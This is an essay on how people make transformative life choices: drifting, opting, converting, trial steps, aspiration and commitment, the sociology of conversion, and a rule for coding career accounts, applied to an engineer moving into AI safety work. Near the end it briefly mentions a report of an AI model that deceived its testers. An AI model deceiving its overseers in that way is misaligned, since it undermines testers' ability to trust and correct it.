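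Not wanting to know something is different from deceiving oneself about it. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit point out that people go to some trouble to avoid information that would burden them with responsibility or lead them to choose badly, and that the goddess Justice wears a blindfold for a similar reason. In the interviews in *Deciding on genetic testing for familial dementia*, many patients and relatives preferred to take one step at a time, concentrating on the immediate decision, waiting for the result, and leaving later consequences until they arose. They were not deceiving themselves, because they accepted that some of those consequences might be unwelcome.

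Ullmann-Margalit's informed spectator also must not have watched the whole process. Hartson and Sherman (2012) studied why people overlook others' wrongdoing when it escalates gradually. They chose observers because, unlike wrongdoers, observers have little need to protect their view of themselves as decent people. If gradual change can mislead even observers, a colleague who has seen the engineer every week may miss a change that an old friend would notice over one dinner.

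### The small-step strategy

A person who follows Ullmann-Margalit's small-step strategy knows that a decision is big and breaks it into reversible trials, though to an observer this can look exactly like drifting. A woman might live with a man before deciding whether to marry him. Ullmann-Margalit wrote that this gives her a foretaste of both her future life and her future self. An academic offered a chair in an unfamiliar country might teach there for a term, then spend a year there with the family, before deciding. By that point, the move may no longer seem big.

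*Breaking Up Rationally*, which quotes the marriage example from the 2006 version, ranks this strategy fourth of five ways to make a transformative choice, below imagining the outcome and learning from other people. It does so because the strategy changes the decision rather than resolving it. This ranking seems too low, since a trial is often how a person learns enough to imagine the outcome at all.

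Janis and Mann's couples who drifted into marriage may have moved in together, met each other's parents and bought a sofa, all in the same order as a couple who were deliberately testing whether to marry. But the couple running the test are ready to part if the answer is no.

Suppose the engineer's 8 for research was only an average. There is a 25 per cent chance that the career is worth 14 to her and a 75 per cent chance that it is worth 6, and she will learn which during the four-day week. If it is worth 14, she carries on and ends with 15.5. If it is worth 6, she returns after one step with 9.5. Before she starts, the trial is worth (0.25 × 15.5) + (0.75 × 9.5) = 11, which is better than the 10 she would get by staying at the bank. If she takes the same first step but then drifts to the end whatever she finds, she can expect only (0.25 × 15.5) + (0.75 × 7.5) = 9.5, which is worse than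 staying.

Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit thought small steps most suitable when people lack reliable information, when circumstances may change, or when a large move might have unintended consequences. They cite computer experiments by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner, who asked people to solve the problems of an imaginary region by, for example, drilling wells, immunising children or improving the care of cattle. Most participants caused disasters because they overlooked side effects. The few who succeeded took small, reversible steps. But Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit also warn that small steps make it hard to plan, may lead to many mistakes, and may require more effort for all the little decisions than one large one would have taken.

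### Trials that change the judge

Dörner's participants could reverse a policy because they still wanted the same thing for the region. The engineer may stop wanting to go back, possibly early in a trial. If she could return without losing anything, and her values shifted by 1 with each step as before, she would value both careers at 9 after the first step. After the second, she would value research at 10 and her old career at 8.

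This doesn't necessarily mean that the trial has failed, since she may have discovered that the work suits her. But a trial tests something only if it could have turned out differently. If a woman would have become attached to almost any kind-hearted man after living with him for a year, her attachment to the man she lives with is weak evidence that she should marry him.

Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit describe small steps as a way to pass the burden of a decision to one's future self. That can be sensible, because the future self may know more and be under less pressure. But when they discuss delegating to other people, they warn that a delegate may not do what the person who appointed her wanted. The same worry applies to the engineer, who leaves it to her later self to judge the trial, because the trial may change her loyalties before she judges it.

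Many trials are also harder to reverse than they sound. A couple who live together sign a lease and come to share their friends, which in Rusbult's terms are investments that make it harder to separate. The visiting academic's partner may have to give up a job to spend the year abroad. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development recommends trying an option out first when a decision is hard to reverse. It also suggests limiting the harm if things go wrong, for example by securing housing before emigrating.

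The engineer can also guard, to some extent, against the change in herself. Before the unpaid leave, she could write down what would make her return, such as losing touch with her sister or finding that the group ignores test results it dislikes. She could keep the first trial short and spend a few weeks away from the group before the next one. She could also ask someone who knew her at the bank, and has not seen her since, to review the list with her. She should not treat the list as binding, because she might learn that one of her old standards was mistaken. But if she departs from it, she should be able to explain why in terms she would have understood when she wrote it.

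### When drifting is reasonable

Nobody could treat every weekend project as the possible start of a new life. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit suggest, as a rough generalisation, that rational people try to keep down the combined burden of making decisions and making mistakes. Most small steps don't lead to a major change, so the effort of examining them all would outweigh the mistakes it prevented.

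Their account of presumptions offers a better policy. Someone who follows a presumption acts on an assumption until she meets evidence against it, and then stops or reconsiders. She doesn't first have to show that no such evidence exists. A person may reasonably presume that a step is as small as it looks. She can drift reasonably as long as the steps are worth taking for their own sake, she could still go back without much loss, and she has seen no sign that the steps are adding up to a large change.

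Someone who is drifting needs to be more careful when each step weakens her ability to judge the next. Ullmann-Margalit gave drug addiction as an example of drifting, and Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit discuss cigarettes and gambling, where each indulgence may seem worthwhile but together they do harm. They suggest that a firm rule, adopted in advance, may then work better than deciding case by case. Someone who knows she gambles more than she intends should set such a rule before she starts playing, rather than wait for a warning sign.

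People who enter AI safety work through a series of courses and fellowships may have little reason to treat the first as a big decision. The engineer had no such reason when she spent a few weekends on her friend's software. Drifting into the four-day week is harder to excuse, because she had already seen two friends change after following a similar path and could have asked them when they stopped wanting to go back. By the time she applied for unpaid leave, she had lost her main projects at the bank and was spending her evenings on the group's work, so she was no longer drifting reasonably if she still thought of the leave as a break from banking.

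## Aspiration and commitment: what the three modes leave out

The engineer could have spent those first weekends on her friend's software for another reason. Suppose her two friends can talk for an hour about why an AI model gave one odd answer. She finds most of these conversations tedious, but once or twice she has glimpsed what absorbs them, and she would like it to absorb her too. So she reads the papers they recommend, asks them to check her work and carries on when she is bored. She isn't opting, because she has made no big decision, or converting, because she could easily stop. She is hardly drifting either, since she is deliberately trying to care about something new.

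*The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of the philosopher Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018), describes such a change as the person's own work. Callard uses "aspiration" to mean the gradual effort to acquire a value that one only partly grasps.

### Learning to care

In an interview with Richard Marshall, Callard discusses how people come to care about things that once meant nothing to them, such as motherhood, fashion or classical music. Explaining this by the influence of other people and events leaves out the work that many of them remember doing. Callard also objects to the explanation that they decided to care, because while she was becoming a philosopher, she didn't really know what a philosopher was or why anyone would want to be one. By the time she knew enough to decide, she already was one. She concludes that acquiring a value is more like learning than like deciding.

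A review in The Philosophers' Magazine contrasts this with the views of Ullmann-Margalit and Paul. According to the reviewer, both assume that deliberation ends in a simple decision and that the change then runs its course. Callard accepts that people have "let's go for it" moments, but Krista Thomason (2019) explains in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"* that Callard treats them as episodes in a longer process. A woman who decides to have a child may have spent years watching her friends' children and imagining herself as a mother. If so, she has begun to acquire a mother's preferences before she decides, and her new values aren't wholly foreign to her.

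Ben Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, replies that this fits some changes better than others. A babysitter can go home and a music student can drop the class, but a parent cannot go back. Many parents also report that meeting their newborn changed them in an instant. So opting may still describe some changes, particularly where people can get little practice beforehand. Aspiration also doesn't cover people who foresee a change without working towards it, like the man who dreaded the values he later acquired as a boring parent.

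Callard also argues that a decision alone cannot give anyone a new value. Suppose the engineer concludes that she ought to care about testing AI models because she has always wanted to protect the public. She may be right, but the next paper will bore her as much as the last one did. She could then try to make herself care, as people join a gym for their health and hope to end up liking exercise. Callard calls this self-cultivation. It serves a value the person already has, so it doesn't explain how she could acquire a fundamentally new one.

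Callard adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If the engineer's new value follows from her old ones, she is only working out what she valued all along. If it doesn't, it is hard to see how acquiring it could be her own doing. Callard answers that both halves judge the later self by the earlier one, whereas an aspirant judges her earlier self by the later one. The engineer looks up to the person she is trying to become and corrects herself by what she can grasp of that person's point of view. This doesn't require the future to cause the present, because her existing desires can cause her to open the paper. But whether she reads it well depends on an understanding she doesn't yet have.

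### A reason with two sides

Callard had already proposed, in *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), that people in this position act on a special kind of reason. Her main example is a student in a music appreciation class. Paul Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, names this student Jane and compares her with a classmate, Brad. Brad wants a good grade and would be glad to get it without learning to appreciate music. Jane wants one too, but would turn down any method that didn't also bring her closer to loving music for its own sake. She doesn't love it yet, so she motivates herself in ways a music lover wouldn't need to, by promising herself chocolate if she listens a little longer and by daydreaming about entering a concert hall. She also can't say to her own satisfaction what she expects to get out of the class.

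Callard concludes that Jane has one reason for listening, with two sides. The proximate side, such as the grade, appeals to Jane as she is now. The distal side is the value of music, which only the later Jane will fully see. Jane would sound like Brad if she mentioned only the grade, and mentioning only the value of music would claim a love she doesn't have. Callard thinks it would be no better to list the two as separate reasons, because that would describe a music lover who is, strangely, taking an appreciation class. She calls a two-sided reason like Jane's proleptic, or anticipatory. Jane knows that her grasp of this reason is defective, and is embarrassed that grades matter so much to her. Similarly, the engineer reads the papers partly to keep up with her friends, and hopes that one day she will read them with nobody to impress.

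Aspiration, unlike drifting, has an aim. Callard says that a young adult who goes to Europe to "find herself" is not aspiring unless she is looking for something more specific. An aim is not enough, though, because ambitious people have aims too. If the engineer wanted to run the research group for the salary and standing, and knew exactly what those were worth to her, she could succeed without changing her values. Callard adds that ambition can turn into aspiration when someone discovers that she has more to learn from a career than she expected.

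Aspiration also differs from the small-step strategy, though the engineer's weekends may look like both. If she were running a trial, finding the papers dull would count against the new career, whereas an aspirant expects to be bored at first and may respond by looking for a better teacher. There has to be some limit to this, or nothing could ever show that she should stop. Callard accepts that after a while it becomes fair to tell an aspirant either to try harder or to give up.

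Converts feel that a new life has taken hold of them, whereas aspirants have to work for theirs. But conversion can lead to aspiration. Wolfson gives the example of Paul Pena, a blind blues musician who came across the music of Tuva, in Siberia. He taught himself throat singing and the Tuvan language, and eventually went to Tuva. The first encounter happened to him, but the rest was his own work. Callard allows for this, since she thinks aspiration begins before the person has any control over it.

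### Trying, pretending and simply changing

Thomason agrees with Callard that people do not change their values through a single decision, but she asks how anyone can tell that a person is aspiring. Suppose someone wants to like yoga. In class she feels confused and uncomfortable, but tells herself she feels relaxed. Callard distinguishes trying to like something from pretending to like it, but also thinks aspirants do some pretending, even to themselves. Thomason doubts that either the person or her friends can always tell the difference, particularly early on. Social pressure makes telling them apart even harder. People think they are supposed to want kale and not doughnuts, so someone may wonder whether she wants to be healthy or just to look like a healthy person.

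The contrast between Brad and Jane suggests a test. The engineer could ask herself whether she would accept her friends' respect and a job in their group if she were never going to find the work interesting. If she would, she is probably pretending, or ambitious. But her answer may be part of the pretence, so it is better to look at what she does when nobody is watching. She might follow up a footnote that no one will ask her about, or drop a question as soon as her friends lose interest in it. Even this may show very little in the first few months.

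Thomason's other objection is that people can acquire a value gradually without aiming at it. She imagines getting up early because that is the only time she can exercise. She begins to wake early on other days too, notices that she has more energy, and goes into the office earlier. Then somebody calls her a morning person, and she is surprised to find it is true. She had some grasp of what was good about early mornings, and she did what an aspirant would have done, but she never set out to change.

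Callard can't exclude this case by requiring a conscious decision, because she writes that people often find they have been aspiring to something for some time without having decided to, such as being less spiteful in a relationship. If she requires more awareness than these people had, she excludes her own example, but if she requires less, many drifters will count as aspirants.

One way to tell whether someone is aspiring is to ask whether she corrects herself. Someone who is trying to be less spiteful winces at her own spiteful remark and does better next time, whether or not she ever made a resolution. The early riser who sleeps in on a Saturday has nothing to correct. By this standard, the engineer who drifted into a four-day week was not aspiring, even though an aspirant might have ended up with the same values.

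Thomason also suspects that academics, who think a lot about their own choices, overestimate how many people change in this deliberate way. There is little research to settle this. Kim and Ferrari, in *Where did aspiration go?*, found that psychologists had largely neglected personal aspiration, and that those who studied how people become wise or virtuous discussed it only in connection with exemplary people.

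### Whether ordinary reasons are enough

Katsafanas accepts that people try to acquire new values, but he doubts that they need a special kind of reason to do it. He used to hate running, but he wanted to enjoy it because it took him outdoors, cleared his mind and challenged him. With practice it became easier, he discovered pleasures he hadn't noticed, such as control over his own fatigue, and he eventually loved running for its own sake. He had enough ordinary reasons to run at each stage, and only the mix of reasons changed.

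He also points out that reasons often combine without adding up. A good athlete wants to win, but against opponents who might beat him. He wouldn't be satisfied by beating children, or by tying his shoes together to make the game harder. Yet nobody would say he has a special kind of reason. People also often have a limited grasp of what they are doing. Someone who quarrels with a friend may know what the quarrel is about but not notice the old jealousy behind it.

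Callard gives a possible reply in her interview with Marshall. A list of a flying arrow's positions, she says, leaves out the fact that it is moving. In the same way, a list of what Jane wants at each moment leaves out the fact that she is coming to want something else. In Callard's view, Jane's dissatisfaction with caring about grades is an attempt to acquire a further desire, not a desire she already has.

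The comparison gives Callard less support than she needs. We can add the arrow's speed and direction at each moment to a list of its positions, and Wolfson in effect makes a similar addition for the learner. He takes up Callard's example of Anne and Sue, who enjoy music equally. Sue is content with that, while Anne wants to appreciate music more, so Callard says that only Anne has a reason to take a class. Wolfson answers that Anne is dissatisfied now. Her dissatisfaction is part of what moves her, and it explains the difference between the two women without appealing to a reason that only her later self will grasp.

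Wolfson's main complaint is that Callard says aspirants partly grasp a value and then treats them as if they didn't grasp it at all. He describes a student who has listened to a difficult piece of music and been baffled, put off and intrigued. She may then read a critic who heard much more in it than she did. She wants to know what she is missing, which is a good reason to take a class. He thinks Callard's own student seems to get almost no pleasure from music and mainly reproaches herself for that. If so, she is acting out of guilt or vanity, which are also familiar motives. Similarly, a medical student may know nothing about most procedures and still want to help sick people, because she has looked after a sick friend.

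These objections seem right about Callard's special reasons. The engineer's curiosity about what her friends see in their work is an ordinary reason that she already has. But it differs from a wish for more money, because she would recognise a higher salary at once, whereas she may not know whether she has seen what her friends see until they tell her. Katsafanas observes that all of Callard's aspirants have such people to learn from.

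The people she learns from may be wrong. Callard holds that nobody can aspire to a bad value, because aspiring is a form of learning and "you cannot learn what is not the case." To her, a would-be gangster is merely ambitious for money and power. Thomason thinks this makes aspiration too moral. Lemmy Kilmister wanted his band, Motörhead, to be the dirtiest rock 'n' roll band in the world, and one can imagine its members working hard to become louder, faster and raunchier. There may be something good in that, even if it is hard to put into words.

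Callard's restriction doesn't help a beginner tell whether she is aspiring. Someone who joins a sect also reads what her mentors give her, persists through boredom and feels ashamed of her old motives. If the sect's values are bad, by Callard's definition she was never aspiring, but she couldn't have discovered this from her own efforts. The engineer is safer if she can check her friends' judgement against something other than their approval. For example, she could find out whether people outside the group can reproduce the faults her friends claim to have found in AI models.

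### Committing oneself

Chang thinks some choices change a person immediately, when the person commits to an option and so creates new reasons for it.

Chang explains this with the example of a child who wants a toy. Having it would make the child feel safe and happy, which gives the parent a reason to buy it, whatever the parent has chosen. She calls this a given reason. If the parent has also committed to the child's needs and interests, the child's wish is also a reason because of that commitment, which Chang calls a will-based reason. To commit, in her sense, is to put oneself behind something, and people can do so without noticing. For example, a man may think of himself as a swinging bachelor although he would give his life for the person he has lived with for decades.

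If choosing creates reasons, a person could justify anything by choosing it, even jumping off a cliff. Philosophers call this worry bootstrapping. Chang answers that a commitment can settle what to do only when the given reasons don't. If a toy would be bad for the child, the parent should not buy it, even after committing to satisfy the child's every desire.

Reasons run out mainly when two options are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better overall and they are not equally good. Chang tests for this by improving one option slightly. Suppose that neither having a child nor remaining childless seems better than the other. If they were equally good, adding a part-time nanny would make having a child the better option. If it doesn't, the two were not equally good, so they must be on a par.

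The engineer's two jobs seem to be on a par, since an extra ten pounds a month from the bank wouldn't settle her decision. But this test is not conclusive, because the ten pounds wouldn't settle it either if one job were clearly better and she didn't know which. She can conclude that the jobs are on a par only after she has found out what she reasonably can about both.

Suppose they are. She might then commit herself to protecting people from dangerous AI models, which is one of the considerations in favour of the new job. Her commitment gives her a new reason to take the job, and that can make it the choice she has most reason to make. If she takes the job without committing herself, Chang would say that she either plumps for it, by taking it arbitrarily, or drifts into it. Chang uses "drifting" more broadly than Ullmann-Margalit does. Someone who knows that a decision is big, but lets fear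 determine what she does, is drifting only in Chang's sense.

It may not be obvious on the day whether the engineer committed herself or plumped, but it could matter later. If the bank offers after six months to take her back for a hundred pounds a year less than she used to earn, this slightly worse job may still be on a par with the research job. If she only plumped for research, she has no reason not to plump for the bank this time, which would leave her in her old job with less money. A commitment to research would give her a reason to stay. It would not justify staying if she learned that the group's work did more harm than good, because that would be a given reason to leave.

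Chang's answer to the bootstrapping worry therefore works, but only when people are right that their given reasons have run out. An engineer who longs to join her friends may tell herself that the jobs are on a par when the new one is plainly worse. Her commitment would then not justify the move, even if it felt just as sincere.

Ullmann-Margalit seemed to treat both options in her cases as rational at the time of the choice, and Chang suggests that this is because they are on a par. If so, the choice doesn't have to be the leap without reasons that Ullmann-Margalit described. But only some big decisions are between options on a par. If the engineer's present values, informed by all she expects to value later, clearly favour the bank, then on Chang's account she can't make the research job the better choice by committing to it.

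### New modes or better descriptions

Callard denies that people can acquire a value by deciding to, while Chang thinks they can create a reason by committing themselves. These claims are compatible, because a person can have a reason to care about something without yet caring about it. If the engineer commits herself to the new work, she has a new reason to read papers about it, but she may still find them dull. She may need to aspire for years before she fully values the work.

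Aspiration is a way of changing one's life that Ullmann-Margalit's three modes leave out, even if aspirants have only ordinary reasons. The two beliefs she used to classify people leave no suitable place for someone who expects to change but thinks she can still turn back, as many aspirants do. But aspiration cannot simply be added as a fourth mode, because her modes depend on what people believe when they choose, whereas Callard describes an effort that may last for years and include several choices. The engineer might drift into her first weekend with the software, spend a year learning to care about the work, and then opt when she signs a permanent contract.

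Commitment is better understood as part of choosing than as a fourth mode. Chang thinks people can commit themselves even in small matters, such as whether to have chocolate mousse or a fruit cup, so commitment isn't limited to big decisions. Her account still improves the description of opting, because it explains what a person can do when she has weighed two lives carefully and found neither better.

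People can also commit after the change has begun. Suppose the engineer has drifted as far as taking unpaid leave when she sees where she is heading. If she compares the two lives still open to her and finds them on a par, she can commit to the one she is already leading. She will still have drifted into it, but she will have a reason of her own to stay.

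## What later accounts can show about the mode

Three years after joining the research group, the engineer who drifted into it tells a newcomer that she left the bank because she read a report about an AI model that had deceived its testers and knew she had to go. But in an email from her first month with the software, she wrote only that she was helping a friend until Easter. She was sincere both times. Her answer to the newcomer makes the move sound like converting, but the mode depends on what she believed when she took each step, and her email suggests she was drifting.

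Most of the evidence about such changes resembles her answer more than her email. People usually explain a change of religion or career after it has happened, and so do people who enter or leave AI safety work. If Ullmann-Margalit was right that a big decision alters what a person notices and treats as evidence, it will also alter what she notices in her own past. The more deeply a change has affected someone, then, the less we can rely on her memory of how it happened. Sociologists of religion have dealt with this problem since at least the 1960s.

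### Watching people convert

In *Becoming a World-Saver*, Lofland and Stark (1965) could check what converts said against what observers had seen. From early 1962 to mid-1963 they followed a small group on the American West Coast that later became well known as the Unification Church. Its members believed that a Korean messiah had come and that God would restore the world to Eden by 1967. Lofland and Stark also interviewed converts' families and workmates, and people who had shown interest but not joined. They counted 21 converts and had full information on 15.

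They concluded that a person joined such a group only if seven conditions came together:

1. She had felt acute tension for a long time.
2. She looked to religion to solve her problems.
3. She had come to see herself as a religious seeker.
4. She met the group at a turning point, such as after losing a job or leaving college.
5. She became attached to at least one member.
6. She had no close ties outside the group, or those ties did not hold her back.
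7. She spent a great deal of time with members.

People who met the first six conditions sincerely professed the belief, but only those who also met the seventh devoted their lives to the group.

The first American converts came largely from one circle of friends. The group's missionary, whom Lofland and Stark call Miss Lee, won over a woman named Bertha. Two of Bertha's neighbours followed, then one neighbour's husband, then his workmate. In Lofland and Stark's words, converting was "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". After turning his life over to Miss Lee, a graduate student said that he had not entirely reconciled her doctrine with his intellect.

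The opposite happened to a newly married student whose wife was uncomfortable with the group. He burst in before a prayer meeting one night and announced in tears that he was leaving, although he still thought the message was probably true. It took him months to stop believing. We know that he left first only because someone recorded what he said that night. If he had first told the story a year later, he might well have said that he left because he had seen through the doctrine.

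All the converts fitted the model, but Lofland and Stark had built it from those same converts. According to Breschel's encyclopedia entry, Lofland later said he had meant it only as an example of how to build a model for a particular movement. Other sociologists tested it more widely anyway.

### How converts rewrite their past

*The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* (Snow and Phillips, 1980) applies that model to the American branch of Nichiren Shoshu, a Japanese Buddhist movement whose members chant to a sacred scroll. Snow took part in the movement for a year and a half, and he and Phillips drew a random sample of 504 testimonies from its newspaper.

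The testimonies are uncertain evidence that converts were unusually troubled before they joined. Members mentioned an average of three personal problems from that time, but some said they had not known about these problems then. One man called his former self "a total loser", then said he had thought he was pretty cool until he began to chant. His unhappiness may have been real, but he learned to see it from the movement, so it may not be why he joined.

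Turning points raise the same difficulty. Of the 330 testimonies with enough detail, 72 per cent mentioned something like a divorce, a lost job or time in the army. But members rarely called these events turning points, and kept the term for moments of insight or renewed faith, which usually came after they had joined. One woman was already giving the movement all her spare time when its leader waved to her at a convention and she felt born again. Someone who knew only the convention story might think she had converted suddenly.

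The evidence for the role of personal ties was stronger. Friends or relatives had recruited 82 per cent of the 330, whereas only 22 per cent had clearly looked at their problems in religious terms beforehand. In *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, Greil and Rudy (1984) compared ten case studies and found that attachment to members mattered in eight. But they warn that many such studies never checked whether people's outlook had changed, so some people counted as converts may only have joined the group.

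Some converts may really have been unhappy when they met the group, even if they would later have remembered unhappiness in any case. Greil and Rudy report two studies that used comparison groups. In one, Catholic Pentecostals remembered a lot of stress, but so did similar people who had not joined the movement. In the other, a researcher measured the well-being of people attending a Unification Church workshop, instead of asking converts about it afterwards. The attendees scored lower than a matched group of outsiders.

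*The Convert as a Social Type* (Snow and Machalek, 1983) calls this rewriting biographical reconstruction. A convert drops some parts of her past, gives others a new meaning, and joins them in ways she would not have thought of before. She may exaggerate or even make up events without meaning to deceive anyone, because she believes she now sees what her life was really like.

She also tends to explain everything by a single kind of cause. Members of Nichiren Shoshu who used to blame their parents, their school or society came to blame themselves. People who joined political movements often did the reverse, like the unemployed American workers in the 1930s who stopped blaming themselves and blamed "the system". So a man who lost his job might later blame either himself or the system, depending on which movement he had joined.

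Snow and Machalek propose identifying converts by the way they talk and reason. This is a sensible way to find out who has adopted a group's outlook, but it can't show how they adopted it. The engineer drifted, but she may talk exactly like a convert if most of her new colleagues tell stories about the day they realised what was at stake.

### Sudden and gradual change

Researchers once took St Paul's sudden conversion as the model. Zinnbauer and Pargament (1998) describe a newer view of conversion as a gradual and rational search, and Rambo (1989) treats sudden and gradual change as the two ends of a continuum. Any figure for how many conversions are sudden depends on when the researcher considers a conversion to begin and end.

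In Lofland and Stark's group, most people who professed the belief took a few weeks or, more typically, a few months to commit fully. A few took a year or more. One woman held out for about eleven months while members pressed her to leave her flat and move in with them. Within two months of moving she was completely dedicated, and she later returned to Germany as a missionary. She wrote of the move, "A complete new life started for me." Her conversion was fast if timed from the day she moved, but it lasted more than a year if timed from when she first took the doctrine seriously.

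Neither figure shows whether she opted, converted or drifted. Someone can feel that she has no alternative after a year of hesitation or after a vision. A slow change is not necessarily drifting, either. Her reluctance to move suggests that she knew it would be a big step, which a drifter would not have known.

### How people say they make big decisions

Shahar Hechtlinger and her colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development study people who know that they are making a decision. They began with published stories, from which they drew the five dimensions described earlier, such as irreversibility and change of self. They then matched these dimensions to simple strategies, including:

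- **Tallying:** count the reasons for and against each option, without weighing them.
- **Elimination by aspects:** drop every option that fails on what matters most, then go on to the next most important thing until one option is left.
- **Ideal self-realisation:** choose what the person you want to be would choose.
- **Minimax inaction regret:** if you would not regret doing something but would regret never having done it, do it.

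They also describe testing the waters, which is close to Ullmann-Margalit's small-step strategy.

One example from Hechtlinger's team is the Iranian judo athlete Saeid Mollaei. Iranian athletes were expected to withdraw rather than face an Israeli opponent, and Mollaei refused, at great risk to himself and his family. In the podcast interview *Shahar Hechtlinger*, from Unraveling Behavior, Hechtlinger explains Mollaei's refusal as a choice for his ideal self, the Olympic champion he dreamed of becoming. The same facts would fit converting if Mollaei felt he could not withdraw. Hechtlinger says the team reconstructed how the people in its examples decided, and that those people might have decided slightly differently.

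Elimination by aspects makes opting and converting especially easy to confuse. Suppose the engineer rules out every job that would not reduce the danger from AI, and only one offer remains. She may say that she had no choice, although she chose the standard that removed the other jobs. To tell which mode she was in, we would have to ask whether she thought she could have used a different standard.

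The researchers then surveyed about a thousand people in the UK about important decisions from the previous two years. Most reported using simple strategies, often ones that involved no trade-offs, but most recommended a more complex method for somebody else making the same decision. *How people make the most important decisions in their lives* (Hechtlinger, Hertwig and Schulze, 2025) extended the work to five studies across the UK, the US, India, Nigeria and Germany. Simple strategies were the most common in every country, and people who used them were as satisfied with the outcome as people who used more complex ones. The gap between what people did and what they recommended appeared only in the Western countries.

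This gap gives Westerners a motive to exaggerate how carefully they decided, since many of them think careful comparison is the right method. But the same people told the researchers they had not used it, so the motive can't have been very strong in the survey. It may be stronger in a job interview or a published memoir, where a person has to defend her decision to people whose opinion matters to her.

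The finding about satisfaction is harder to interpret because the researchers could not assign strategies at random, and people may save complex methods for their most difficult decisions. Hechtlinger also speculates that people find ways to approve of what they cannot undo. Like other surveys of decisions, these probably missed many drifters.

### Asking before the change

Asking people before anything has happened to them avoids relying on memory. Cognitive scientists have tried this with imaginary choices. In the model they used, a person compares her present self with a possible later one, and judges the later self's life partly by that self's values and partly by her present ones. The weight on her present values is *α*, which is much like *w* in Pettigrew's method.

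In one experiment, people imagined two doors, one leading to a puppy they could stroke for five minutes and the other to a mild electric shock of the same length. Before choosing, they could press a button that would make them enjoy the shock even more than the puppy. On a scale from −100 to 100, people typically rated the puppy at about 70 and the shock at about −65. The button would raise the shock to 20 points above the puppy, or 90. On the model, pressing it and taking the shock is therefore worth:

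90(1 − *α*) − 65*α* = 90 − 155*α*

This is more than 70 only if *α* is below about 0.13. In the experiment, 31 of 64 people pressed the button. This nearly even split could mean that most people give their present values a weight near 0.13, or that some give them no weight and others a great deal. When the button would only make the puppy more enjoyable, 71 per cent of another group pressed it. One person who declined compared pressing it to taking a drug, so some people seem to object to having their preferences altered at all.

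A five-minute change in an imaginary room is very different from a new career. The modellers also distinguish how people think about such a choice from what actually leads them to make it. That distinction matters less for identifying the mode than it may seem, because Ullmann-Margalit's modes depend on what the person believes. If the engineer writes on the day she signs that she could still say no, her note is good evidence that she thought she had a choice, even if she is wrong about why she signed.

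### Which way accounts are likely to err

Snow and Machalek's evidence that people rewrite their pasts comes from converts, so the claims here about people who opted or drifted are inferences. A person who opted will probably overstate how much she deliberated. She may remember her list of pros and cons but forget that she wrote it after making up her mind. A convert is likely to compress months of doubt into one evening. A drifter may come to believe she had a plan, because each step now looks like preparation for the next. Janis and Mann's observation that people enter careers through small commitments would be hard to confirm from CVs, because almost any series of jobs looks intended on a CV.

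Drifters have the most to gain from changing their story, since "I never really decided" is a weak answer when someone asks why they do their job. Suppose that of 100 people who changed careers, 60 drifted, 30 opted and 10 converted. If 20 of the drifters now describe a plan and another 10 describe a sudden realisation, the 100 accounts will show 30 people drifting, 50 opting and 20 converting. Opting will look like the most common way to change careers, although twice as many people drifted as opted.

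People can also understate how much they planned. Someone who planned her career ruthlessly may say she fell into it, because this sounds modest or because the plan hurt somebody. It helps to know which kind of story a person's colleagues admire before deciding how to correct her account.

### A rule for coding personal accounts

To classify a personal account, a reader can ask four questions about each important step, looking for evidence from when the step was taken before relying on what the person says now.

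| Question | Useful evidence from the time | Treat with caution |
|---|---|---|
| Did her core values change? | What she read, argued about and gave up, before and after | "I was blind in those days" |
| Could she have gone back? | Leave agreements, savings, offers from her old employer | "There was no way back" |
| Did she think she had a choice? | Other applications, requests for advice, lists of options | "I had to", or "I weighed everything" |
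| Did she think the step was big? | What she told her family, the end date she expected | "I knew it would change my life" |

If her core values stayed the same, none of the three modes applies, however dramatic the move was. If they changed and going back became impractical, the answers to the last two questions identify the mode. If both answers are yes, she opted. If the only no is about the choice, she converted, and if the only no is about the size of the step, she drifted. Two noes are the combination that has no name. Someone who expected to change but thought she could turn back may have been running a trial or aspiring. Where the evidence doesn't answer a question, the right code is "unknown".

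When no record from the time survives, Greil and Rudy advise trusting people's memories of events more than their memories of motives and feelings. The engineer is more likely to be right that she moved to a four-day week in March than that she was desperate to leave the bank by then. Her bank can also confirm the date.

Records from the time need some scepticism too. An application letter describes a lifelong interest because the applicant wants the job, and a resignation letter may omit a quarrel. A message to a sister, or a form that gives a return date, is often better evidence, because the writer had less reason to present her life as a story.

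In the engineer's case, the email about Easter and a leave form with a return date in September suggest drifting. But the week before she signed the permanent contract, she wrote to her sister that she could still refuse, and that if she signed she would probably never want to go back. She drifted into the leave, then opted when she signed the contract. The report she described to the newcomer came out two months after her leave began, so it may have helped her decide to sign, but it cannot be why she took leave from the bank.

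## How people enter AI safety work

The engineer's move involved both drifting and opting, but many people who enter AI safety work may have done neither. For example, a student might start worrying about AI at 16 and still be worried when she finishes a computer science degree. At 25 she has two offers, one from an AI company's safety team and one from a chip design firm. The safety job suits her, pays enough, and wouldn't hurt her chances if she applied to the chip firm again in two years, so she takes it. She expects to want the same things afterwards, so the umbrella method works for her.

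She has made an ordinary decision, and such decisions are a serious alternative to all three of Ullmann-Margalit's modes as an explanation of how people enter the field. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research to test AI models for deception, seems to have made one too. In his first week at university, in 2015, somebody gave him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of machines cleverer than people. He then studied machine learning to prepare for AI safety work, but worried about money and about giving up a stable career until he got a grant in 2022. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a grantmaker at the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), tells his story along with others that the grantmaker admits are partly cherry-picked.

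If Hobbhahn's values changed, they probably changed years before he had a job offer. To classify cases like his, we have to look at how people came to care about the risk as well as how they came to work on it.

### Believing in the risk and working on it

In *Nobody understands what makes people snap into AI safety*, Issa Rice, who keeps a personal wiki, complains about people who say they believe in AI safety but do nothing about it. Something extra seems to make others "snap" and devote their lives to the work. Rice doesn't know what it is, and can say only that it was probably missing in 2016 and present by 2019.

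Rice doesn't describe any decision from the three years in which the change could have happened, so the coding rule classifies the change as "unknown". The word "snap" suggests converting, but Rice's inability to date the change more precisely doesn't fit that well. The change may have been slow, or it may have been quick and Rice has forgotten when it happened.

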